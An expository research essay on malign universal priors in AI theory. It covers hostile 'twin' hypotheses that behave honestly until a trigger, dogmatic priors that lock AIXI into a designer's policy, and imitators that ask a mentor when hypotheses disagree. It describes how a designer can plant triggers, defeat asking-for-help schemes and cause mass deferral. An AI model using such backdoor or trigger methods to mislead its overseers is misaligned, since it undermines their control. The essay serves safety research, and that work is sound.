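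An input such as "a mushroom with blue gills" doesn't identify an observer, but the honest program may not need to model a universe. The conditional bound depends only on the length of the answer rule. If the rule takes 40 bits and an inhabited universe takes at least 128 (Xu's low estimate), each such universe starts with at most $2^{-88}$ times the weight of the rule. But the answer may depend on complicated human behaviour. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor considers a predictor that forecasts what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. No short rule is likely to give that answer, so the honest hypothesis may have to contain a detailed model of the person or a whole universe.

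A speed prior penalizes the simulators' hypothesis for the computation needed to run their universe. If that takes $10^{100}$ steps, the simple speed prior adds a penalty of 332 bits, compared with only 40 for a local model that takes $10^{12}$ steps. A benign program that simulates our whole universe gets a similar penalty to the simulators' hypothesis, so a speed prior helps only if a reasonably short and fast local model exists. Xu notes that some universes may produce intelligent life quickly enough that the simulators' hypothesis would still get the most weight.

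Taylor's stronger objection is that a hostile hypothesis can reason abstractly about what simulators would probably do instead of simulating its universe step by step, and such reasoning can be both short and fast. A commenter asked how it could predict what the simulators would send without simulating them. Abstract reasoning might predict their general aims, but an effective false message may require more detail. Taylor also reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably safe if they can't reuse parameters in several places, because each step of computation then needs its own parameters and so, in effect, adds to program length.

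### Hypotheses that include the predictor

The remedy closest to Wyeth's diagnosis is *naturalised induction*. A naturalised predictor treats itself as a physical part of the world, and its hypotheses specify where in the world its computation takes place. It can then use the fact that someone is feeding its data into a predictor of this kind, which rules out locations such as stars and dust clouds. Taylor suggests that this could give honest hypotheses the same anthropic update as the simulators get. Nobody has a complete definition of such a predictor.

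Commenting on Taylor's post, Kosoy proposes a practical step in this direction, which is to let hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code using few bits. The instruction "find the place in spacetime where this code runs" would then be short. If the code is one megabyte long, a program that had to contain it would need eight million extra bits. A program that can refer to it needs only a search routine. Kosoy suggests shortening the descriptions of physics models in the same way, and perhaps also the descriptions of the rules that link physics to the predictor's sensors.

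However, Taylor argues that simulators can also exploit a naturalised predictor. They can guess the data it has seen, build many real copies of it, and feed each copy those data followed by a message of their choice. Most predictors that have seen those data would then be the simulators' copies. A predictor that estimates where it is being run would correctly assign a high probability to being one of these copies, and would therefore forecast the simulators' message. Access to the source code doesn't help, because the copies run the same code.

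Excluding simulations wouldn't stop this either, because the observer could be physically real. Taylor points out that the simulators could use real planets as "zoos", where life develops much as it did on Earth, and send tiny machines to alter what the person in the sealed room writes.

Taylor next considers weighting each predictor by how much of the universe its decisions affect. A natural Earth may influence a large region of space, while a zoo is under its owners' control. But this requires knowing in advance which regions matter. If the weighting overvalues a useless region, the simulators can give their zoos access to it and regain their majority. Taylor is pessimistic about finding the right measure before the predictor has learned anything about the universe, and reports that Christiano agreed. Matolcsi's proposal to weight answers by importance has the same problem.

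In her comment on the post, Kosoy replies that nobody has to design this measure by hand if the predictor belongs to an agent with the right goals. Such an agent would automatically care more about the cases where its actions matter most. But she concedes that this moves the problem to how the agent gets its goals. If it learns them by observing a human teacher, simulators who can distort its forecasts of the teacher can also distort its goals.

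Kosoy therefore splits the task into two steps. Letting hypotheses access the source code using few bits should first bring the weight of the honest hypothesis close to that of the hostile ones. The agent would then learn its goals only from periods in which the surviving hypotheses agree about the teacher's behaviour, and give little importance to periods in which they disagree. Each time it observes the teacher during a disagreement, the hypotheses that were wrong lose weight. Kosoy considers it plausible that an agent could learn useful short-term goals this way, but she doesn't offer a proof. The method also depends on the first step, because if a hostile hypothesis still leads by 710 bits, the predictor is nearly certain at the trigger and the agent detects no disagreement.

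## Agents that act on the predictor's forecasts

A predictor that learns every outcome sees the next bit whatever it forecast, so the data can refute its false hypotheses. An agent that acts on its forecasts may never see the data it needs, because a false belief can keep it from taking the one action that would test the belief. A universal machine that lengthens the true hypothesis's program by only a few bits can therefore harm an agent permanently.

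The standard example is AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that read the actions so far and give probabilities for the next percept, just as a conditional predictor's programs read an input and forecast only the answer. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. Its *value* is the expected total of future rewards, discounted so that distant rewards count for little and the total stays between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under a mixture of all the environments, weighted by a universal prior. Like the predictor, AIXI is an ideal, because no program can compute that policy.

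Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can have no equivalent of the invariance theorem for predictors. Laurent Orseau had already proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense. The difficulty arises because an agent acts, unlike a passive sequence predictor.

### When every action looks the same

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior requires an agent with a finite lifetime, meaning one that ignores all rewards after some step $m$. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. The designer's machine reads $m$ random bits, one for each step, before it runs an ordinary program. At each step where the bit is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the program. The program is then equally likely to receive either action, whatever the agent does. Under this *indifference prior*,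 the first $m$ percepts don't depend on the agent's actions, so all policies have the same value and the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Experience doesn't help the agent. Suppose one action really gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. At best, the agent can work out after each step whether the machine's random bit would have had to swap the actions. The bits are independent, so this doesn't help it predict the next step. If it breaks ties with a coin, the rewards look like coin flips to it, and it incurs about one bit of log loss per step, or $m$ bits over its lifetime. The detour adds exactly $m$ bits to the error bound, so the bound holds, but the agent's lifetime is too short for the bound to be useful.

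Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits. The designer also has to know the agent's lifetime, since the result fails if the agent lives longer than the machine allows for.

### Obedience for fear of losing all reward

The second construction, the *dogmatic prior*, does not require the agent to have a finite lifetime. The designer picks any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", and defines an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

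With a detour of $k=10$ bits, the twin gets a share of 1023/1024 and the ordinary mixture gets 1/1024. The two predict the same percepts while the agent complies, so these shares never change. No policy can have a value above 1, so

$$\text{value of departing}\;\le\;\frac{1023}{1024}\cdot 0+\frac{1}{1024}\cdot 1\;=\;\frac{1}{1024}.$$

The value of complying equals the policy's expected value under the ordinary mixture, because the twin matches that mixture. If this value is more than 1/1024, complying is the only optimal action. An agent whose expected value from complying always stays above 1/1024 never departs from the policy, so it never sees the evidence that hell doesn't exist.

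Suppose the designer's policy pulls lever A, which gives a reward of 0.01 each time, while lever B would give 0.9. Suppose also that the ordinary mixture has correctly inferred both rewards from a manual.

| Action | Value according to the twin | Value according to the ordinary mixture | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull A forever | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Switch to B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

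The agent pulls A forever, although it would get ninety times as much from B.

A trainer could try to break the habit by withholding rewards for compliance. The agent departs once the reward it expects from complying falls below a small threshold, because it then has almost nothing to lose. But the designer can easily lower this threshold, since each extra bit of detour halves it. With twenty bits, the threshold is about one in a million, so an accidental reward of 1 every 100,000 steps would be enough to keep the agent obedient.

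Leike and Hutter derive a more general result from this. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as that policy does in every environment. The proof uses the fact that distant rewards count for little. If each reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the first 459 steps account for more than 99 per cent of the total weight. There are only finitely many possible histories of that length, and under the ordinary mixture, the policy's expected reward is positive after each of them. The designer can therefore make the detour long enough to push the threshold below the smallest of these expected rewards. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the same method can enforce any policy, computable or not.

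### Where the predictor's guarantee stops short

The dogmatic prior doesn't violate any bound on forecasting errors. The detour can still add at most ten bits of log loss to the agent's forecasts of its percepts, and in the lever example it adds none. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Hutter that the agent also learns the value of its own policy. If $\pi$ is that policy, $\mu$ the true environment, $\xi$ the agent's mixture and $h_t$ the history up to step $t$, then with probability 1

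$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\;\to\;0.$$

Accurate forecasts do not guarantee good decisions. The bound covers only forecasts about actions that the agent takes, but choosing well also requires accurate forecasts about the alternatives. The difference between the best possible value and the value of $\pi$ therefore need not shrink. After a million pulls of lever A, the agent has missed 890,000 units of reward, even though it predicted every percept as well as the ordinary mixture would have.

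In sequence prediction, a twin loses its weight when it causes an error. A threat of hell causes harm without being carried out, so the harm doesn't count toward the limit on total prediction error. The laboratory that never tests the one useful compound makes the same kind of mistake, but AIXI makes it systematically because it selects its own tests.

The problem can appear even when the agent's task is to predict a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that guesses only every third bit correctly. With a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception. When it expects the prescribed guess to be wrong, it loses nothing at that step by guessing differently, so it departs from the policy.

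An agent can also stop experimenting without a malicious designer. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever, and considers an early switch to 1 more likely than a late one. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

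At the start, trying the second action once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if a try at step 100 fails, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and another try has a value of at most 0.455. The best policy under this prior is then to stop trying, even if the second action would have given rewards from step 200 onwards. This agent gives up after evidence that most people would accept as a reason to stop, whereas a dogmatic prior can prevent even the first try.

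### Scores that depend on the judge's machine

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of the policy there. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the judge uses the same machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter showed that the result can be the opposite if the machines differ.

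Suppose AIXI, running on an ordinary machine, begins with a certain action. The judge's machine gives a weight of 1023/1024 to an environment in which that first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. On this judge's scale, every policy that begins with that action, including AIXI, scores at most 1/1024, and every other policy scores at least 1023/1024. Conversely, if the judge's machine is ordinary and AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. With a suitable choice of the judge's machine, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

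Another defense of AIXI was that it is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds on every universal machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. Two different policies must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

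Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing, and the intelligence score distinguishes them only relative to a chosen universal machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but say it may still serve as a gold standard.

### Teaching the agent before it chooses

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a remedy in reply to Stuart Armstrong, who had presented these results to a wider audience. In a learning phase before the agent acts freely, an operator overrides its controls and makes it try various actions. In the lever example, one forced pull of lever B is enough. The twin predicted a reward of 0 with certainty, so a reward of 0.9 eliminates it, and from then on the agent values its actions as the ordinary mixture does. Kosoy expected different universal priors to lead to the same result after a long enough learning phase. She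 conceded that an absurd prior would need an absurdly long learning phase, so someone still has to rule out the worst priors.

The operator also has to know which actions to force. One critic imagined a prior with a large weight on an environment exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone destroys the sun. No training exercise can refute that. With the ten-bit detour, if this twin of our environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the forbidden action, that action has a value of at least 1023/1024. Once the agent is free, it takes the action unless it already expects more than 99.9 per cent of the maximum reward, and the outcome refutes the twin only after the agent has acted.

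A threat can also survive the learning phase if the machine's designer knows when the phase ends. The twin punishes only departures made after the phase is over, so the actions forced during it provide no evidence against the twin. A learning phase therefore works best against an unlucky machine rather than a malicious one, because an unlucky machine's false threats are unlikely to begin just when the training stops.

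The same critic also doubted that the phase was needed, because an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced, and one with a bad prior may keep a dangerous belief however long the phase lasts. The phase would be useful for a prior between these extremes that reliably becomes good after a known amount of forced experience, but the critic knew of no proposal for one.

### Exploring until the machine stops mattering

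Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than would be optimal under its prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two goals for such an agent, neither of which depends on the universal machine. Both concern the shortfall between the agent's value and the best value still attainable from its current position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the shortfall's average over time does.

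Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent in their setting could achieve strong optimality, and that weak optimality was possible for some ways of discounting future rewards. Leike and Hutter still listed strong optimality as impossible in 2015, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presented an agent called Inq that achieves it if its horizon is bounded. Inq explores at random times, and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

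*Thompson sampling*, which achieves the weak goal, draws an environment at random according to the current weights. The agent acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. With the ten-bit dogmatic prior, the agent would need 1,024 draws on average to get an environment without the threat of hell. If the best policy in that environment is to depart, the agent departs and discovers that the threat was empty. With a twenty-bit detour, it would need about a million draws. Each additional bit of detour doubles the delay but adds only one bit to a predictor's error budget.

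BayesExp, another weakly optimal agent, explores whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold that falls over time. If one departure would reveal whether the threat is real, the agent with the ten-bit prior expects to gain about 0.011 bits from departing. It therefore departs by the time the threshold drops below that amount.

But an agent that explores this much will also try things that destroy it. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also note that an agent can satisfy the weak criterion by entering a trap, because the criterion compares its performance only with what is still achievable inside the trap.

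Cohen and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event then either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to become unable to destroy itself. A slightly weaker version holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

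In the proof, suppose the agent tries some plan only $n$ times, although it keeps having the opportunity. Some computable environment matches the true one until the plan's next trial and then gives a reward of 1 forever. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment must therefore try the plan again, however little weight its prior gives this environment. The same argument applies after every further trial. If each trial carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is about one in 23,000.

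Many reinforcement learning algorithms avoid this problem by assumption. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter write in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that these algorithms typically assume an *ergodic* environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption is reasonable for a video game that restarts after each loss, but not for an agent that can break its own hardware or kill someone.

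### Caution as reasonable behaviour

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring when the risk seems too great. Wyeth went further in his 2025 response to criticisms of AIXI, arguing that Leike and Hutter's results are natural and no real obstacle to the theory. He holds that the choice of machine encodes some knowledge about the world, so a universal prior shouldn't be expected to represent complete ignorance. He also holds that an agent is right to avoid an experiment it believes would be disastrous, and that a general agent can't be expected to do better. Wyeth has since described the malign-prior argument as a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration. He and Hutter have also begun to examine other common objections to AIXI mathematically in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which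 concerns agents that are part of their own environment.

Wyeth's defence is convincing if the prior reflects what someone actually knows. But a malicious machine's prior reflects whatever its designer wanted the agent to believe, so an agent that acts reasonably on it does what the designer wants.

Wyeth also suggests a way to correct such beliefs without letting the agent act freely. AIXI still learns from whatever history it receives, so people can give it a suitable record of actions and percepts. A record with one harmless departure would eliminate the threat in the lever example. But the people who compile the record must guess which false belief to test, and they can't safely record what happens after an action that might destroy the sun.

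## Predictors that ask when their hypotheses disagree

People who compile a training record for an agent have to guess which false belief to test. A predictor can do part of this work by answering when its hypotheses agree and asking someone for the true answer when they don't. A twin first disagrees with the honest hypothesis at its trigger, so asking then exposes the twin before anyone relies on the forecast.

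A predictor that asked whenever any of its hypotheses disagreed would ask every time, because a universal prior contains programs for every possible next answer. The predictor therefore has to ignore hypotheses below some weight, but a malicious universal machine can give the true hypothesis less weight than any threshold fixed in advance.

### Learning without mistakes

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a form of learning for cases where mistakes are harmful. An opponent may choose the inputs. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and then observe the true answer. The run fails if the learner gives a single inaccurate answer, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit.

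If the list of hypotheses is finite and the answers contain no noise, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all agree on the next input, it predicts the answer they give. Otherwise it asks for the answer and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Each question removes at least one, so $N$ hypotheses lead to at most $N-1$ questions. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to predict whether there will be a fight on any evening.

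When the remaining hypotheses agree on an answer, checking it wouldn't help the learner choose between them. If the list includes both the honest mushroom rule and its twin, for example, the learner asks about the first mushroom with blue gills, because the two rules disagree about it. Taylor (2016) listed detecting such ambiguous cases as a research topic for AI safety, and cited this framework as a precedent for guaranteeing zero significant mistakes.

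Ruling out mistakes can require a huge number of questions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give the example of a rule that says yes to exactly one string of $n$ bits. A learner that guesses no until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the string. If the learner must never make a mistake, it has to ask about every new string until it finds the right one, which can take $2^n-1$ questions.

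### Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extended the idea to infinitely many hypotheses and to answers that involve chance. Their predictor forecasts what a demonstrator, such as a human expert, would do next, and then acts in the demonstrator's place. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that gives probabilities for the next action after any history. The programmers set a threshold $\alpha$ in advance. At every step, the imitator does the following:

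1. It updates the models' weights, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. These form the top set.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns.
4. It picks each action with that lowest probability, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to act.

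For example, suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The first three are in the top set. If they give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the lowest probability any of them gives is 0.5 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The imitator therefore says "yes" with probability 0.5, says "no" with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.4.

As long as the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. The imitator will therefore never, on its own, choose an action that the demonstrator would never take.

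### What the theorems guarantee

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The inverse of the model's posterior weight starts at $1/w$ and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. For this bound to keep the risk of dropping the true model below 1 per cent, $\alpha$ must be less than $w/100$.

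The second theorem limits the questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbf E\sum_t\theta_t^3\;\le\;s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because this bound cubes the probability of asking, it is weaker than a limit on the number of questions. A probability that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ satisfies such a bound but leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and infinitely many in the long run. The bound also grows like $1/w^4$ if $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of $w$. Each extra bit of detour therefore multiplies it by 16, but adds only one bit to an ordinary predictor's error bound.

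The third theorem concerns bad events. Suppose an event would happen within the first $t$ steps with probability $p$ if the demonstrator always acted. Suppose also that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Then the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

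The total risk also includes $\alpha/w$ for losing the true model. The theorem's bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but very slowly. With two actions, $w=1/1024$ and $\alpha=w/100$, $s$ is about $5\times10^{19}$. Over 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events with $p$ below $10^{-100{,}000{,}000}$. The theorem shows that an imitator can keep unlikely events unlikely in a world that never resets, but it gives no useful figure for ordinary risks.

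The method can perform far better than its bounds guarantee. In a toy example, the demonstrator chooses four restaurant features for each of three demanding clients of a travel agency, and the imitator starts with 531,441 models of her. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked about 487 questions on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem's bound is about $2\times10^{50}$ if the models start with equal weights. However, the example did not include models designed to mislead the imitator.

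### Ten bits of detour

The following calculation, which is not from the literature, applies the threshold rule to the hostile machine with $k=10$. Suppose the data have ruled out every hypothesis except the true rule, which has a share of 1/1024, and its twins, which split the rest. All of them give definite answers.

Suppose first that there is a single twin and $\alpha$ is 1/100. The true rule is then outside the top set. At the trigger, the imitator consults only the twin, so it gives the false answer with certainty and doesn't ask. An ordinary predictor would have learned from the outcome, but the imitator learns only from its questions, so the twin keeps its weight and the error recurs whenever the trigger does. A threshold that is too high can therefore remove the limit on total error as well.

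With $\alpha=1/2000$, the top set includes the true rule. The true rule and the twin disagree at the trigger, so the predictor asks one question, and the answer rules out the twin. The predictor makes no errors, whereas an ordinary predictor using the same machine would give a false prediction a probability close to 1.

The designer can respond by dividing the weight among 1,023 twins, each with a share of 1/1024 and its own trigger. All of them enter the top set. At each trigger, one twin disagrees with the rest, so the predictor asks a question, removes that twin and continues, for a total of 1,023 questions. However the twins were arranged, an ordinary predictor would give the true answer a probability of one half or less at most ten times. In this arrangement, it would do so only once, when a single twin is left. With a detour of twenty bits, the same attack forces more than a million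 questions, while an ordinary predictor would give the true answer a probability of one half or less at most twenty times.

Training the predictor first doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the demonstrator many times in a row at the start, which usually raises the true model's weight considerably. But they note that this fails if most models behave almost identically during that period, as twins are designed to do.

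### Exchanging errors for questions

At each of the 1,023 triggers, all hypotheses but one agree. Even so, a cautious predictor may have to ask, as Paul Christiano explained in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced Cohen and colleagues' paper. In his example, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction on one unknown occasion, and only the true hypothesis predicts something else. On every other occasion, the one hypothesis that differs from the rest is a bad one. The predictor can't tell which occasion is the catastrophic one, so it has to ask each time.

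Sayedi and colleagues calculated how many questions a learner saves if it may make a few mistakes. In their setting the learner sees the true answer after every prediction. With $N$ hypotheses and $m$ permitted mistakes, it needs at most $(m+1)N^{1/(m+1)}$ questions. For the 1,024 hypotheses on the hostile machine, this gives:

| Permitted mistakes | Maximum number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
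| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 |

The first row comes from the rule that never allows a mistake. The last comes from always following the majority, where each mistake removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With one permitted mistake, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 32 hypotheses disagree with it and asks otherwise, so each question removes at least 32 hypotheses. After a mistake, fewer than 32 remain, and the learner asks at every disagreement.

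This trade-off is excellent when the machine is badly chosen, but not when it is malicious. If all 1,023 twins give the same false answer on the crucial occasion, only the true rule disagrees, so the learner follows the majority and makes its one permitted mistake there, as the designer intended.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to save questions without accepting such a mistake. Her rule assumes that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least $\delta$ and that all malign hypotheses together weigh at most $\varepsilon$. For yes-or-no questions, the predictor answers if all hypotheses agree or if one side leads by more than $\varepsilon$, since the malign hypotheses alone couldn't have produced that lead. Otherwise it asks. While the surviving weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, the two sides are nearly equal at every question, so each answer removes about half of the weight. After that,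 each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight $\delta$ or more. The total is roughly

$$\log_2\frac1\varepsilon+\frac\varepsilon\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent and $\delta$ at 0.1 per cent, this is about 17 questions. On the hostile machine, $\varepsilon/\delta$ is 1,023 and the rule saves nothing. Kosoy also pointed out a gap in the assumption that any answer from a harmless hypothesis is safe, because actions that each come from a different harmless hypothesis can be dangerous in sequence.

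Christiano accepted the sketch for definite answers, but thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more even on an ordinary machine. Cohen was more optimistic, because he expected most false models to fail together on early data and the rest to err on the same few occasions that matter most, where one question can remove many of them. The models could exhaust the people who answer by spreading out their errors, but each model would lose by doing so while the others benefited. Christiano replied that when many models would err on the same occasion, a question is likely there, which makes other occasions more attractive. The twins on a malicious machine don't have this coordination problem, because a single designer sets all their triggers.

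### Later work on asking for help

Two later papers confirm that the number of questions depends on how hard the mentor is to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that each decision has some chance of causing irreparable harm. It proves that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable by the usual standards, the rate of questions can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this positive result to agents that seek reward in environments with irreversible changes, by letting the agent transfer what it has learned between similar situations.

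Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use expected reward instead of disagreement to decide when the agent should defer to a mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal prior also allows a large negative reward $-L$. An agent used to high rewards therefore avoids anything new enough that $-L$ might follow. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to $-1$ or below, and also at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. They also prove that the agent itself never brings about an unprecedented event with a simple enough description, though a mentor may.

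A hostile machine can weaken this caution, as an expected-value calculation shows. Suppose the agent's routine is worth 0.9. After some new action, a twin with a share of 1023/1024 predicts a reward of 1 forever, while the ordinary hypotheses all predict $-L$ forever. The action is worth $(1023-L)/1024$, so the agent avoids it only if $L$ exceeds about 101. Each extra bit of detour roughly doubles this threshold. If $L$ is too small, the agent takes the action without consulting a mentor because it expects a high value.

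A larger $L$ makes approximation harder. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) calculates how far an approximate predictor must raise its threshold for deferring so that it defers whenever the ideal agent would. If the approximation gap is $\eta=0.01$ bits and training covers every situation as often as it arises in use, the error in value is at most about 6 per cent of the range of rewards. For rewards between $-102$ and 1, that is about 6 units, and raising the threshold by that much from $-1$ puts it above the highest possible reward, so the agent would always defer. The guarantee is even weaker after a rare history, because the permitted gap grows in inverse proportion to the history's probability. Suwandi also gives an example in which the approximate and ideal agents defer at the same times but don't avoid the same events.

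Neural networks raise a further problem, because training usually produces one network rather than a weighted list of hypotheses. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree. Another commenter replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake.

### A known bias, a reliable answer and time to ask

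Choosing $\alpha$ requires knowing how small the truth's weight might be. Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on this and call it one of the main weaknesses of their results. If the machine is merely unlucky, setting $\alpha$ low to be safe may be enough, though the predictor will ask more questions. A malicious designer who knows $\alpha$ only needs to add a detour long enough to push the truth's weight below it. If someone else chooses $\alpha$ after the machine is designed, they need a trustworthy upper bound on the machine constant relative to an ordinary machine, and the constant has to be small enough that people can answer the resulting questions.

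The answers must also be true, because in the version for definite answers a single false reply permanently removes the honest rule. The imitator avoids this by treating whatever the demonstrator does as correct, including mistakes, so its guarantee is only as good as the demonstrator. If nobody can answer a question yet, such as whether an untested compound will work, the predictor has to wait for an experiment.

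Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking never makes a safe course of action unsafe, an assumption she said people should question. For example, a car about to hit something can't wait for a reply. Christiano noted that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. A designer could cause this deliberately by giving every copy of a predictor a twin whose trigger is the first sign of an emergency. Even with $\alpha$ set correctly, all the copies would then ask at once, and any copy that stopped waiting and used its most heavily weighted hypothesis would act on the twin's prediction.
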